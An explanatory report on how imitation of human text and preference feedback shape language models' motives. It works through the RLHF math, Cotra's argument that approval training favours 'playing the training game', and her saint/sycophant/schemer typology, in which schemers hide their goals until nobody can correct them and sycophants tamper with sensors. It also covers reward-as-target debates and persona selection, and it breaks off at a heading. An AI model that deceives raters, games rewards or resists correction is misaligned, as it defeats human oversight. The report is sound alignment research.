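# How preference feedback and imitation of human text shape what trained language models want

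## How language models are trained, and what it means for one to have a motive

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in several rounds, first on an enormous body of mostly human writing, then on examples of good answers, then on judgements about which of two answers is better. People who use these systems readily say that the systems want to please, to help, or perhaps to stay switched on. Any of the rounds could in principle produce such a want, so it matters what each one rewards and what would have to be true of a program for "want" to be the right word.

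### Learning to predict text

Pre-training, the first and by far the largest round, consists of one exercise repeated trillions of times. The model reads a document up to some point, gives its probabilities for the next token, and then receives the token that the author actually wrote. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Over a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it comes to

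$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers (its weights) and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities they produce. A token that the model thought 50% likely costs 0.69; one that it thought 1% likely costs 4.6. After each batch of text an algorithm nudges the weights in whatever direction would have made the loss smaller.

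This formula has no term for truth, usefulness or decency. A model gets the lowest possible loss when its probabilities match how often people write each thing in each context, mistakes included. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good assistant should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers about the subject, which is roughly what faithful imitation would produce. People also flatter, bully and admit errors in writing, so a good predictor has to be able to continue text of each kind.

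Researchers call a model at this point a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of quiz questions are common in text. The example comes from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter.

Post-training, the name for everything that turns a base model into an assistant, is small by comparison. The best public figures come from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code of every stage. Pre-training there ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. A further 100 billion tokens of "mid-training" followed, a term that *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies to any intermediate phase whose data are more specialised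 than the general mix and smaller in amount. Of the roughly 56 days that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took, about 47 went on the base model and nine on all the rest, and those nine included repeated runs to try out different settings. (The boundary is blurrier than the day count suggests. The Olmo 3 team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training mix, so their "base" model had already met a good deal of assistant-like text.)

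The first step of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, which is more imitation. The model sees a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, and the loss is the same as before except that only the tokens of the answer count:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert describes the result as a model that learns how to respond but not how to ask. He says each update is typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pre-training, because the data are much narrower and larger updates would make the model overfit them.

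People used to write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, but now other language models often do. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on their demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The resulting system, InstructGPT, is the usual reference point for the whole procedure. Olmo 3's reasoning models learned from more than two million examples, most of which had reasoning and answers written by other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. "Imitation of human text" is still a fair description of pre-training, but supervised fine-tuning now often imitates human text only indirectly, through the output of models that were trained on it.

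### From paired judgements to a score

Demonstrations are expensive, and what they can teach is limited because somebody has to be able to write the good answer. Choosing between two answers is much easier than writing either. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, gives this as the main reason for collecting preference feedback, which consists of judgements about which of two or more answers is better.

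A list of verdicts is not yet something that a training algorithm can maximise. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each item a positive strength $p$, and suppose that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, positive or negative, and for two answers to the same prompt the formula becomes

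$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either one. An answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins about 95%.

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It learns from pairs of answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the preferred answer scores clearly higher. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

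Only differences between scores matter here. Add ten points to every answer to a given prompt and each predicted preference stays as it was, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. And the gap measures how reliably judges prefer one answer, not how strongly. An answer that nearly everyone finds very slightly nicer will end up further ahead than one that 60% of judges think vastly better. (Meta's Llama 2 had an extra term to bring the strength of preference back in. Llama 3 dropped it, having found that it helped less at larger scale.)

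The signal is also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for labellers whose ratings they had been trained on, and 69.6% of the time for other labellers. That small drop suggests that the models had learned something the labellers shared and not only individual quirks, but what they shared need not be good judgement. Lambert points out that a single score has to combine honesty, helpfulness, tone, length and format with the labeller's culture and the design of the rating screen. If labellers even slightly favour answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn that too, because the loss doesn't distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones.

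### Reward minus a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model that maximises only expected reward should put all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, even if the reward perfectly records what people want. In real runs, this tendency appears as repetitive text and a loss of fluency.

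So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model produces answers that the starting model would seldom produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty keeps the text varied and keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, so that the reward model's scores remain informative.

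Modest amounts of feedback have a large effect under this objective. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Several variants are now in wide use. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and aims for the same optimum as training with a reward model. In AI feedback, a model judges the answers. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes "character training" at Anthropic, in which the model ranks its own answers against a written list of traits, with no human data. Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces such judgements with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the reference or code passes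 its tests.

A recent training recipe can use all of these with little direct human judgment. To make preference pairs for the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. They assumed the larger model's answer would generally be better, so nobody compared the two. The reinforcement learning that followed used about 105,000 prompts. Automatic checks scored mathematics, code and the following of precise instructions, and another language model graded ordinary conversation.

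### Where text and feedback meet

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and a short one. Define a new distribution by taking the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplying it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescaling so that everything adds up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad \text{that is,}\quad \pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot e^{r/\beta}.$$

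If we take logarithms, solve for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, the objective becomes $-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a constant, $\beta\log Z(x)$, that training cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the model that maximizes the objective is $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that take many steps, with a whole trajectory in place of a single answer.

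The text that the model imitated determines $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the feedback determines $r$, so each affects the model's behaviour through a separate factor in this product. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, RLHF is more like updating an existing distribution than teaching a new skill.

Suppose a user states something false, and the model can either agree or correct the mistake. The starting model agrees 20% of the time. The reward model scores agreement one point above correction, which (by the Bradley–Terry formula) means that judges choose the agreeing answer in about 73% of comparisons. With only two options the optimum is easiest to work out in odds: multiply the starting odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. The starting odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. With $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is $e^2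 \approx 7.4$, the new odds are 1.85, and the model agrees 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and the model agrees more than 99.9% of the time. Here are a few other starting points with the same one-point gap:

| Agreement in the starting model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
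| 20% | 40% | 65% | 99.98% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | over 99.99% |

In the bottom row, with $\beta = 1$, a model with no leaning of its own ends up matching the judges, at 73%. With a weaker penalty, the same judgements from the same people produce a model that almost always agrees. Nobody in the example wanted that result, which comes from optimising hard for a mild preference.

The top row shows that an answer with no starting probability can never be selected, however well it would score, because zero times anything is zero. Real language models give every string of tokens some probability, however tiny, but in practice training can only reinforce an answer that the model produces at some point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises a probability of one in a million to about 2%, but a training run that samples a hundred thousand answers would most likely never produce that answer.

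The formula seems a good guide to which way training pushes a model and what it pushes against, but a poor guide to exact percentages. It describes the end point of an idealised process, and real runs stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. Many recent recipes have no penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed it to allow freer updates and saw no instability, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, lists GLM-5 and the newer Kimi models among others trained without it. These are mostly recipes for outcome-based training; according to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still keep the penalty. Without the penalty, the formula no longer applies as written, though Lambert notes that a model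 that learns from its own samples still tends to settle on solutions close to where it began.

The two factors are less separate in practice than in the formula. The starting model for RLHF has normally had supervised fine-tuning, perhaps on answers from models that had already had preference training, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already reflects some feedback. Human text also influences $r$, because the reward model and any AI judge started as language models.

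### What counts as a motive

Everything so far concerns which answers a model gives and how often, but it doesn't settle why the model gives them. Two networks could assign identical probabilities to every answer in the training data and compute those probabilities in quite different ways.

In this report, a motive is a learned tendency to choose actions because the model expects them to lead to a certain result. "Expects" means only that the model's computation includes some estimate of the consequences and that the choice depends on it. The definition is neutral about whether the model is conscious. Someone who knows a model's motive can predict what it will do in a new situation by working out which action would lead to that result.

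A motive depends on the consequences of a response, whereas a habit ties the response to a kind of situation regardless of the consequences. We can tell them apart by changing the consequences while keeping the situation looking the same. Suppose training has made the model from the example agree with users' mistakes, and a user with an obvious stake in a false claim mentions that an independent examiner will mark the model's reply for accuracy. A model with a habit of agreeing will still agree. One that wants a good mark will correct the claim. One that wants to please this particular user will agree, but should start correcting him if he says, and seems to mean, that he would rather hear about his errors. A model may also agree without any desire to, because it takes the user's confidence as evidence that the claim is true. Such a model should give way on obscure questions but not on obvious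 ones, such as whether Paris is in France.

A test like this can easily give the wrong result. If the model doesn't understand what the examiner would do, a real motive will look like a habit. A large enough collection of habits can also look like a motive in any finite set of trials. Situations far from anything in the training data are the most informative, because the model has had no chance to form habits for them.

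When asked what it cares about, an assistant may state a value such as honesty. Training shapes this answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ as it shapes any other, raising its probability if judges like it. The objective contains no term that links the answer to what the model does when honesty has a downside, so any link has to come from how the network generalises, and only observing the model's conduct can establish it. Ouyang and colleagues faced a version of this difficulty in 2022. They could not measure honesty by comparing the model's output with its beliefs, because they had no way to read those beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true.

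In general, the training record cannot reveal a model's motive any more than the model's own testimony can. In most training conversations, the accurate answer is also the one that pleases the user and the one that scores best. A model that pursues accuracy, one that pursues the user's pleasure and one that pursues the score will then behave alike, earn the same reward and receive the same updates, so training does not favour one over another. Rafailov and colleagues prove a narrower, formal version of this point. If two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they imply the same preferences between answers and the same optimal model, so even a complete record of choices would not identify the reward function behind them. This ambiguity is harmless because the behaviour is the same on every prompt. Problems arise when different motives produce the same behaviour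 on every training prompt but different behaviour on other prompts. Economists face a similar problem with people, and Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that what people choose is not the same as what they prefer.

One might still doubt that this kind of training produces motives rather than a very large stock of habits. In a 2009 paper that Lambert quotes, Singh, Lewis and Barto give a reason to expect motives. They argue that when a reinforcement learner builds up estimates of future reward, the things that predict reward begin to act as rewards themselves, and they compare this with incentive motivation in animals. The argument applies only loosely to language models, because it concerns systems whose behaviour follows an explicit estimate of future reward, called a value function. InstructGPT's training used a value function as an aid to the algorithm. Olmo 3's training has none;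 it compares the reward of each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Any motive in such a model would have to form inside the language model itself, out of whatever pre-training had left there.

When several motives fit the same training, the training score alone can't determine which one the model ends up with. In the behavioural selection model, this depends on how well each motive would win reward, which favours a motive for approval wherever approval and merit differ. In persona selection, it depends on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which already contains many human characters with motives of their own.

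## The view that training on approval produces a model that seeks approval

A rater who mistakenly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark down the answer "Canberra", so a model that could foresee this would score better by answering "Sydney". According to one view, such cases determine whether a model learns to want to be right or to want approval, because the two motives earn different rewards only when the rater is wrong. Ajeya Cotra (2022) sets out the argument at length in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*.

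Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at computers. Magma then trains Alex by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with rewards that depend heavily on human judgement. It makes Alex as capable as possible and takes only obvious safety precautions. Cotra assumes this to see where the training would lead if nobody took special care, and doesn't claim that real companies will behave this way.

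Cotra's argument begins with the raters, some of whose mistakes are systematic and so don't average out. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding heliocentrism than by explaining it, and she thinks modern raters probably have similar blind spots. Milder distortions are common, such as a barista earning more tips by being charming. Similarly, a plan that makes a supply chain visibly more efficient may please its reviewers even if it leaves the chain exposed to a rare but costly shortage.

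Her argument also requires a model that knows enough to anticipate these mistakes. "Situational awareness" is her term for a model's grasp of what it is, who is training it and how. She judged that GPT-3 had little of it. With the right prompt, it would name OpenAI as its maker, but it couldn't reliably predict a description of its own architecture. Alex would be more like a literature student who knows exactly how the professor's politics affect the grading. Magma would have good reasons to encourage this awareness, because an assistant works better if it knows that it is one, and because Magma wants Alex to do machine-learning research, among other jobs.

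Now compare two policies. Under plain honesty, Alex gives the answer it takes to be true. Under what Cotra calls "playing the training game", it gives whatever will look best to the people handing out rewards. Suppose the raters err predictably on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training prompts, and that on those prompts the answer they like scores $\Delta$ more than the honest one. If the two policies agree everywhere else, the difference in average reward is

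$$\bar R_{\text{game}} - \bar R_{\text{honest}} = \varepsilon\Delta,$$

which is positive however rare the errors are. With no errors at all the policies tie, and honesty still doesn't come out ahead.

That calculation assumes a model that predicts its raters perfectly. A model that predicts them poorly will sometimes flatter a rater who would have preferred the truth, and the loss from these mistakes could easily exceed $\varepsilon\Delta$. The argument is therefore stronger for a capable model than for a weak one, and Cotra accordingly expects the risk to grow as models improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a position paper from the same year, predicts that "situationally-aware reward hacking" will result from the same two causes, faulty rewards and a model that understands its situation.

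Cotra thinks the obvious remedies change which answers earn approval, but training still rewards Alex for seeking approval. More thoughtful raters still have blind spots, though subtler ones. If Magma sets traps in which lying seems to be rewarded, Alex gains by learning to recognise the traps. If Magma punishes misconduct after the fact, Alex gains by avoiding only what somebody might later discover. She does expect these measures to remove most of the visible problems, such as prejudiced remarks or reckless deletion of files. This makes the view hard to test, because it predicts good behaviour in ordinary use.

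The weakest step in the argument is from "this policy would score higher" to "training will produce it". Some people have told Cotra that honesty may be an especially simple or natural policy, which training would find first and then keep. She answers that it would be rash to bet on a training process being strong enough to produce a transformative AI but too weak to find a policy that predictably scores higher. This is a reasonable warning against relying on luck, but it has less force if earlier training has already made the model strongly inclined towards honesty. Cotra says little about that possibility. In her story, prediction and imitation give Alex its knowledge and skills, and its motives come mostly from later training.

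### Saints, sycophants and schemers

The best-known names for the possible results come from an earlier essay, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021). Cotra asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can interview candidates and watch them work, but can't check references and doesn't know what good management looks like. Three kinds of candidate can pass the interview: saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want to keep the child happy or to satisfy the letter of the instructions; and schemers, who want the company for purposes of their own.

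| | What it pursues | What it does where raters err, in training | What it does once people can't correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | The real interests of the people it works for | Gives the better answer and loses reward | Goes on helping |
| Sycophant | Approval | Gives the answer that raters like | Keeps everything looking good, if need be by tampering with cameras and sensors |
| Schemer | Something else, such as knowledge of physics | Gives the answer that raters like, to protect its own aim | Drops the pretence and pursues its aim |

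A sycophant in this sense is more dangerous than the word suggests. Cotra's examples include a financial adviser that puts its clients into Ponzi schemes because the reported returns are excellent, and a biotechnology model that secretly releases pathogens for which it already has the cure. If people notice this behavior and punish it, the model may become a saint or learn to hide what it does. Cotra doesn't see how an observer could tell which had happened.

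It isn't obvious why training on approval would produce schemers, which are indifferent to approval. In Cotra's example, engineers at a company like Magma are training a model to design drugs. Early on, learning more chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so a drive to understand them wins approval almost as reliably as a drive for approval would, and training may happen to produce the drive for understanding first. (She compares this to an image classifier that was meant to recognise a kind of object by its shape but learns to recognise it by its redness. If every training example is red, training doesn't push the classifier to learn the shape.) Later the model realises that it is in training and that further training would alter its drive for pure knowledge. It wants to run enormous particle-collider experiments one day, so it behaves like a perfect drug designer until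 nobody can change it. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses the term "deceptive alignment" for this case and treats schemers as the main worry of the three.

By 2022 the distinction between sycophants and schemers mattered less to Cotra. A model that cares about reward might care about a number in a data centre, about certain people entering that number, or about those people believing that it has done well. A sufficiently powerful model could secure any of these more reliably by force or deception than by good work. Cotra was also pessimistic about saints. An early drive to help people would raise a model's reward, but acting on it straightforwardly would lose reward wherever raters were wrong. A helpful motive could therefore survive training only if the model pursued reward as ruthlessly as it would with any other motive. From the outside, that motive would then look the same as dozens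 of other possible ones.

Much of this depends on the model having long-term aims, and Cotra reports that optimists doubt it will. They expect a model to be more like a tool or a bundle of habits, or to have aims that stay within one task. They also tend to think that a model rewarded for honesty on questions people can check will probably stay honest on questions they can't.

### How a motive gains influence

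Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, has put the selection argument in a more general form. In its behavioural selection model, each of an AI's motives favours certain actions, and when an action earns reward, training increases the influence of the motives that favoured it. One can then guess which motives a trained AI will have by asking which would have favoured rewarded actions and how much influence each had at the start.

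A toy version makes this easier to see. Let $w_i$ be the share of influence that motive $i$ holds, let $\bar R_i$ be the average reward of the actions it votes for, and let $s$ measure how much training has taken place. Suppose that influence grows in proportion to reward, so that

$$w_i(s) \;\propto\; w_i(0)\,e^{s\bar R_i}.$$

This has the same shape as the optimum of RLHF, with motives in place of answers.

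Suppose honesty starts with 90% of the influence and approval with 10%. Raters err on 5% of prompts, and on those prompts the answer they like scores one point higher. The odds on approval start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of $e^{0.05s}$, where $s$ is the amount of training. At $s = 100$ that factor is about 148, and approval has 94% of the influence. If better raters err on only 1% of prompts, the same amount of training leaves approval with 23%. Reducing the errors slows the shift toward approval but doesn't reverse it, though slowing it may be enough if training stops early.

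A schemer that votes exactly as the approval motive does would earn the same reward on every prompt, so the ratio between their shares would stay where it started. The same is true of a patchwork of cruder drives, such as agreeing with confident users, praising drafts and sounding certain, if each drive controls the output only where it earns reward. Cotra thinks it quite plausible that Alex would end up with a complicated set of drives like this, much as evolution selected people for having descendants and left them with desires for friendship, money and prestige.

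So the selection argument is better at ruling out motives than at identifying the one training will produce. It counts against any motive that regularly gives up reward in training, as plain honesty does if raters make foreseeable mistakes. Among the motives that fit, the outcome depends on each one's starting share and how easily training can build it. In practice a schemer may be at a slight disadvantage, since it has to reason from its goal in physics to pleasing the rater and could make a mistake. Motives in real networks also overlap, so a single update can strengthen several that rely on the same parts of the network.

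### Does reward become the thing wanted?

Alex Turner, a researcher who works on reinforcement learning and alignment, objected in 2022 that this whole way of talking misdescribes what reward does. In the simplest algorithms that train on a model's own answers, the change to the weights after an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $b$ a baseline, such as the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. Reward appears here only as a multiplier. It determines how strongly the update reinforces the computation behind the answer, and the model need never observe it.

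Turner's example is a robot whose trainer rewards it for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is computing things about rubbish and bins, so reward strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later discovers the button its trainer presses to deliver reward. If it cares about tidiness, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would turn it into a robot that presses the button and leaves rubbish on the floor. A network would come to want reward only if thoughts about reward were already helping to produce the rewarded behaviour. Turner adds that the selection argument would also imply that animals care about reproductive fitness as such, because evolution selected for it, but they do not.

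People who favour the selection argument can accept nearly all of this. Reward strengthens whatever came before it, and as long as tidiness and reward coincide, a desire for tidiness gains as much influence as a desire for reward would. But if the trainer mistakenly rewards a room that only looks tidy, the desire for tidiness favours an action that earns less reward, and so it loses influence. A motive to please the grader can also gain influence on every task, while a motive concerning rubbish gains it only on tasks that involve rubbish. Turner allowed that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-directed thinking for this reason.

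Whether a system pursues reward also depends on the algorithm. Turner had in mind methods that adjust a policy directly. The writer known as gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Their exchange prompted a later forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which asked for proofs or experiments that would settle when reward is the target and when it isn't. The clearest case of a system that pursues reward is one that plans ahead by estimating the reward of each option.

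In 2022, Turner asked why an untrained agent would have any thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. In 2025, he wrote that he had failed to appreciate what pre-training supplies to language models, and that RLHF may well reinforce such thoughts. Pre-training data includes text about raters, grading and flattery, so a computation roughly like "what would this reader like?" is available from the first feedback update. His general point still holds, since a computation can be available without coming to control the model's behavior. But his objection now seems much stronger against a desire for the reward number than against a desire to please the reader, because the reader is present in nearly every prompt and the number never appears in the conversation.

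De Font Reaulx, in slides for a 2026 symposium, offers an alternative to treating reward as either the goal or a blind reinforcer. He treats reward signals as observations from which an agent infers what is valuable. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though no new reward is involved. An agent built like this could in principle discount a rater's approval as a faulty measurement. Ordinary preference training may not produce such an agent, since the update described above simply increases the probability of whatever answer scored well.

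### Looking inside a model trained on preferences

Most of the dispute so far concerns what happens inside a network. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for an internal signal in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They began with 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule and found the point where it satisfies the rule. They then subtracted the network's average activations before that point from its average activations after it. The difference is a direction in the network's activations, which they call the value axis.

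The direction also affected the model's behavior outside the guessing game. When Jiang and colleagues pushed activations along it during competition mathematics problems, the model expressed more confidence and backtracked less often. Pushing the other way made the model express doubt and change its approach. They therefore interpret the direction as an estimate of whether the model's current approach will succeed.

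The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model with direct preference optimisation, each to pick one favoured word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The copies picked their word 27% of the time before training and 88% after. The share of trials in which the favoured word had the highest reading on the value axis rose from 21%, about chance, to 36.2%, with increases in 44 of the 50 copies. The effect carried over to ordinary sentences that contained the word. It also appeared in programming, where copies told to use their favoured word in variable names wrote shorter solutions with fewer comments, as the original model did when the researchers pushed it towards high value. Training copies to avoid a word had the opposite effect.

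This is evidence that preference training can do more than make an answer more likely. The training objective doesn't include the value axis, yet the rewarded word acquired some of the internal signs of things going well. This doesn't show that the models came to want the word. After training, they chose it 88% of the time, but it had the top reading in only about a third of trials. The readings rose when the word was in the assistant's own answer but hardly changed when it was in the user's list of options, and raising an option's value in that list didn't make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that the axis tracks the assistant's confidence in its own course, not how desirable the word is.

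In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues describe a second direction that relates more closely to approval. They built this "boundary axis" by comparing the paragraph after the first +1 with the paragraph that earned it. In the ten trained copies they examined, the favoured word's reading on this axis rose in the user's list as well as in the answer. Pushing an option along the axis in the original model raised how often the model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that the axis encodes how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn the user's approval.

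The effect was small, as was the model, and the preferences were artificial. Still, an internal estimate of approval that influences choices is one of the parts an approval motive would need. The missing test is whether a copy trained to favour "grapefruit" stops choosing the word once the user says he has come to dislike it.

### Whether imitation would be safer

A developer who thinks approval is risky to train on could instead leave a model as a predictor of human text and get useful work from it by conditioning. This means giving the model a context, such as the title page of a careful research paper, whose natural continuation is the text the developer wants. By early 2023, several people in AI safety were arguing that RLHF was less safe than conditioning or plain imitation.

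In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on the method, much of which he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible route to alignment is for people to judge a model's actions by their expected consequences and to train the model to act in ways they judge well. He has always expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a model might behave well only until it no longer needs to. But he argues that more ambitious schemes, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques, and that researchers can study the failures of feedback properly only after somebody has built it. He also suspects that the claim that feedback is worse than imitation is false at a given level of usefulness, and that the difference is small.

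One commenter replied that a pure predictor has a safeguard that feedback removes. The probabilities of its outputs roughly match those in the real world, so one can reason about what it is likely to produce. Training it to be nicer distorts those probabilities in ways nobody can trace, and shifts the model toward simulating characters with aims. Christiano answered that supervised fine-tuning already produces nearly all of these differences, and that a predictor conditioned on "the action that leads to consequence X" would bring back most of the dangers of RLHF. He granted that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to produce outputs that people rate highly, including by means that harm them. He was agnostic about scheming, and said that existing arguments made it plausible but didn't justify 90% confidence over 50%.

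The formula for the optimum of RLHF gives Christiano some support. If a predictor is conditioned on its answer being approved, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each answer proportional to its original probability multiplied by the chance that a rater would approve of it. In the earlier example, a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time. If raters approve of agreement 73% of the time and of correction 27% of the time, conditioning on approval raises agreement to 40%, the same figure that RLHF gives with $\beta = 1$. Both methods therefore pick up the raters' bias, but RLHF can push the model much further toward approved answers if a developer lowers $\beta$. Because the model also learns from its own attempts under RLHF, it may find ways of pleasing raters that no human author thought of. Conditioning on the quality of the work instead of on approval would avoid the bias, but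 only if the predictor's standard for good work is more accurate than the raters'.

### Approval as a human drive

People also receive a great deal of approval and disapproval as they grow up, and most of them don't become sycophants or schemers. Steven Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, attributes this to a drive he calls Approval Reward. When someone is paying attention to us, their pleasure feels good to us and their displeasure feels bad. The drive then generalises to occasions when we only imagine what they would think. Byrnes holds that it fires perhaps thousands of times a day and underlies much of ordinary morality, including pride in following a rule when nobody is there to see. On his account, someone saving for a car is usually enjoying the pride of having a sensible plan, as well as enduring discomfort for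 a later benefit.

An engineer can't create this drive just by giving approval. Byrnes considers a trainer who secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", along with a tendency to deceive. The button's reward depends only on what the trainer sees, whereas the human brain can respond to a person's own thoughts and intentions, so a shameful plan feels bad even if it would succeed. Preference feedback has the same limit as the button, because a reward model scores the text of an answer and has no access to the reasons behind it.

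Byrnes connects this with scheming. A person whose deeper values come from Approval Reward can be content for those values to change if the people she admires would approve. An agent without Approval Reward that wants some result also wants to keep wanting that result, because losing the desire would make the result less likely. Cotra's drug designer hides its love of physics for this reason.

Byrnes thinks that whether an AI will have anything like Approval Reward depends on how people build it. Agents that learn mainly by reinforcement will lack it unless programmers write it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do, and the idealised utility maximisers of theory don't have it at all. Language models, however, already show some of the behaviour that the drive produces in people, which Byrnes attributes to their imitating humans, who have the drive. Pessimists reply that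 the resemblance is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, partly because he doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI. But if his explanation is right, the models' desire to deserve approval came from human text, and feedback on their answers alone could have taught them only the desire to receive it.

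## The view that human text supplies the character and feedback selects it

Byrnes's suggestion that language models act human because they imitate humans belongs to an older line of thought. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon with few goals of its own that could take the shape of many agents. In September 2022, a writer known as janus turned the comparison into a general account. On this account, a network that has learned only to predict text is a "simulator", and it simulates the people whose words it continues without necessarily sharing their aims. A good predictor can continue a villain's speeches or those of the hero who defeats him, and it will write the villain's downfall if the story seems to be heading there.

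Andreas (2022) made a more cautious case in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argued that a model can infer from a passage what sort of agent probably wrote it, including the agent's beliefs and goals. The inference then affects what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what they say. He thought the models of the time did this unreliably. He was responding to critics, who often concluded that a model trained on documents could learn nothing about purposes because documents record what people wrote but not what they were thinking.

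By 2025 companies had built chat assistants on top of such predictors, and the writer known as nostalgebraist asked who the assistant was supposed to be. Nostalgebraist argued that developers had told the models to play a helpful AI that hardly anyone had described, which left a "void" that each model had to fill by guessing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) then named this view and collected the evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. They did not claim the idea was original.

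### Why predicting text takes a model of people

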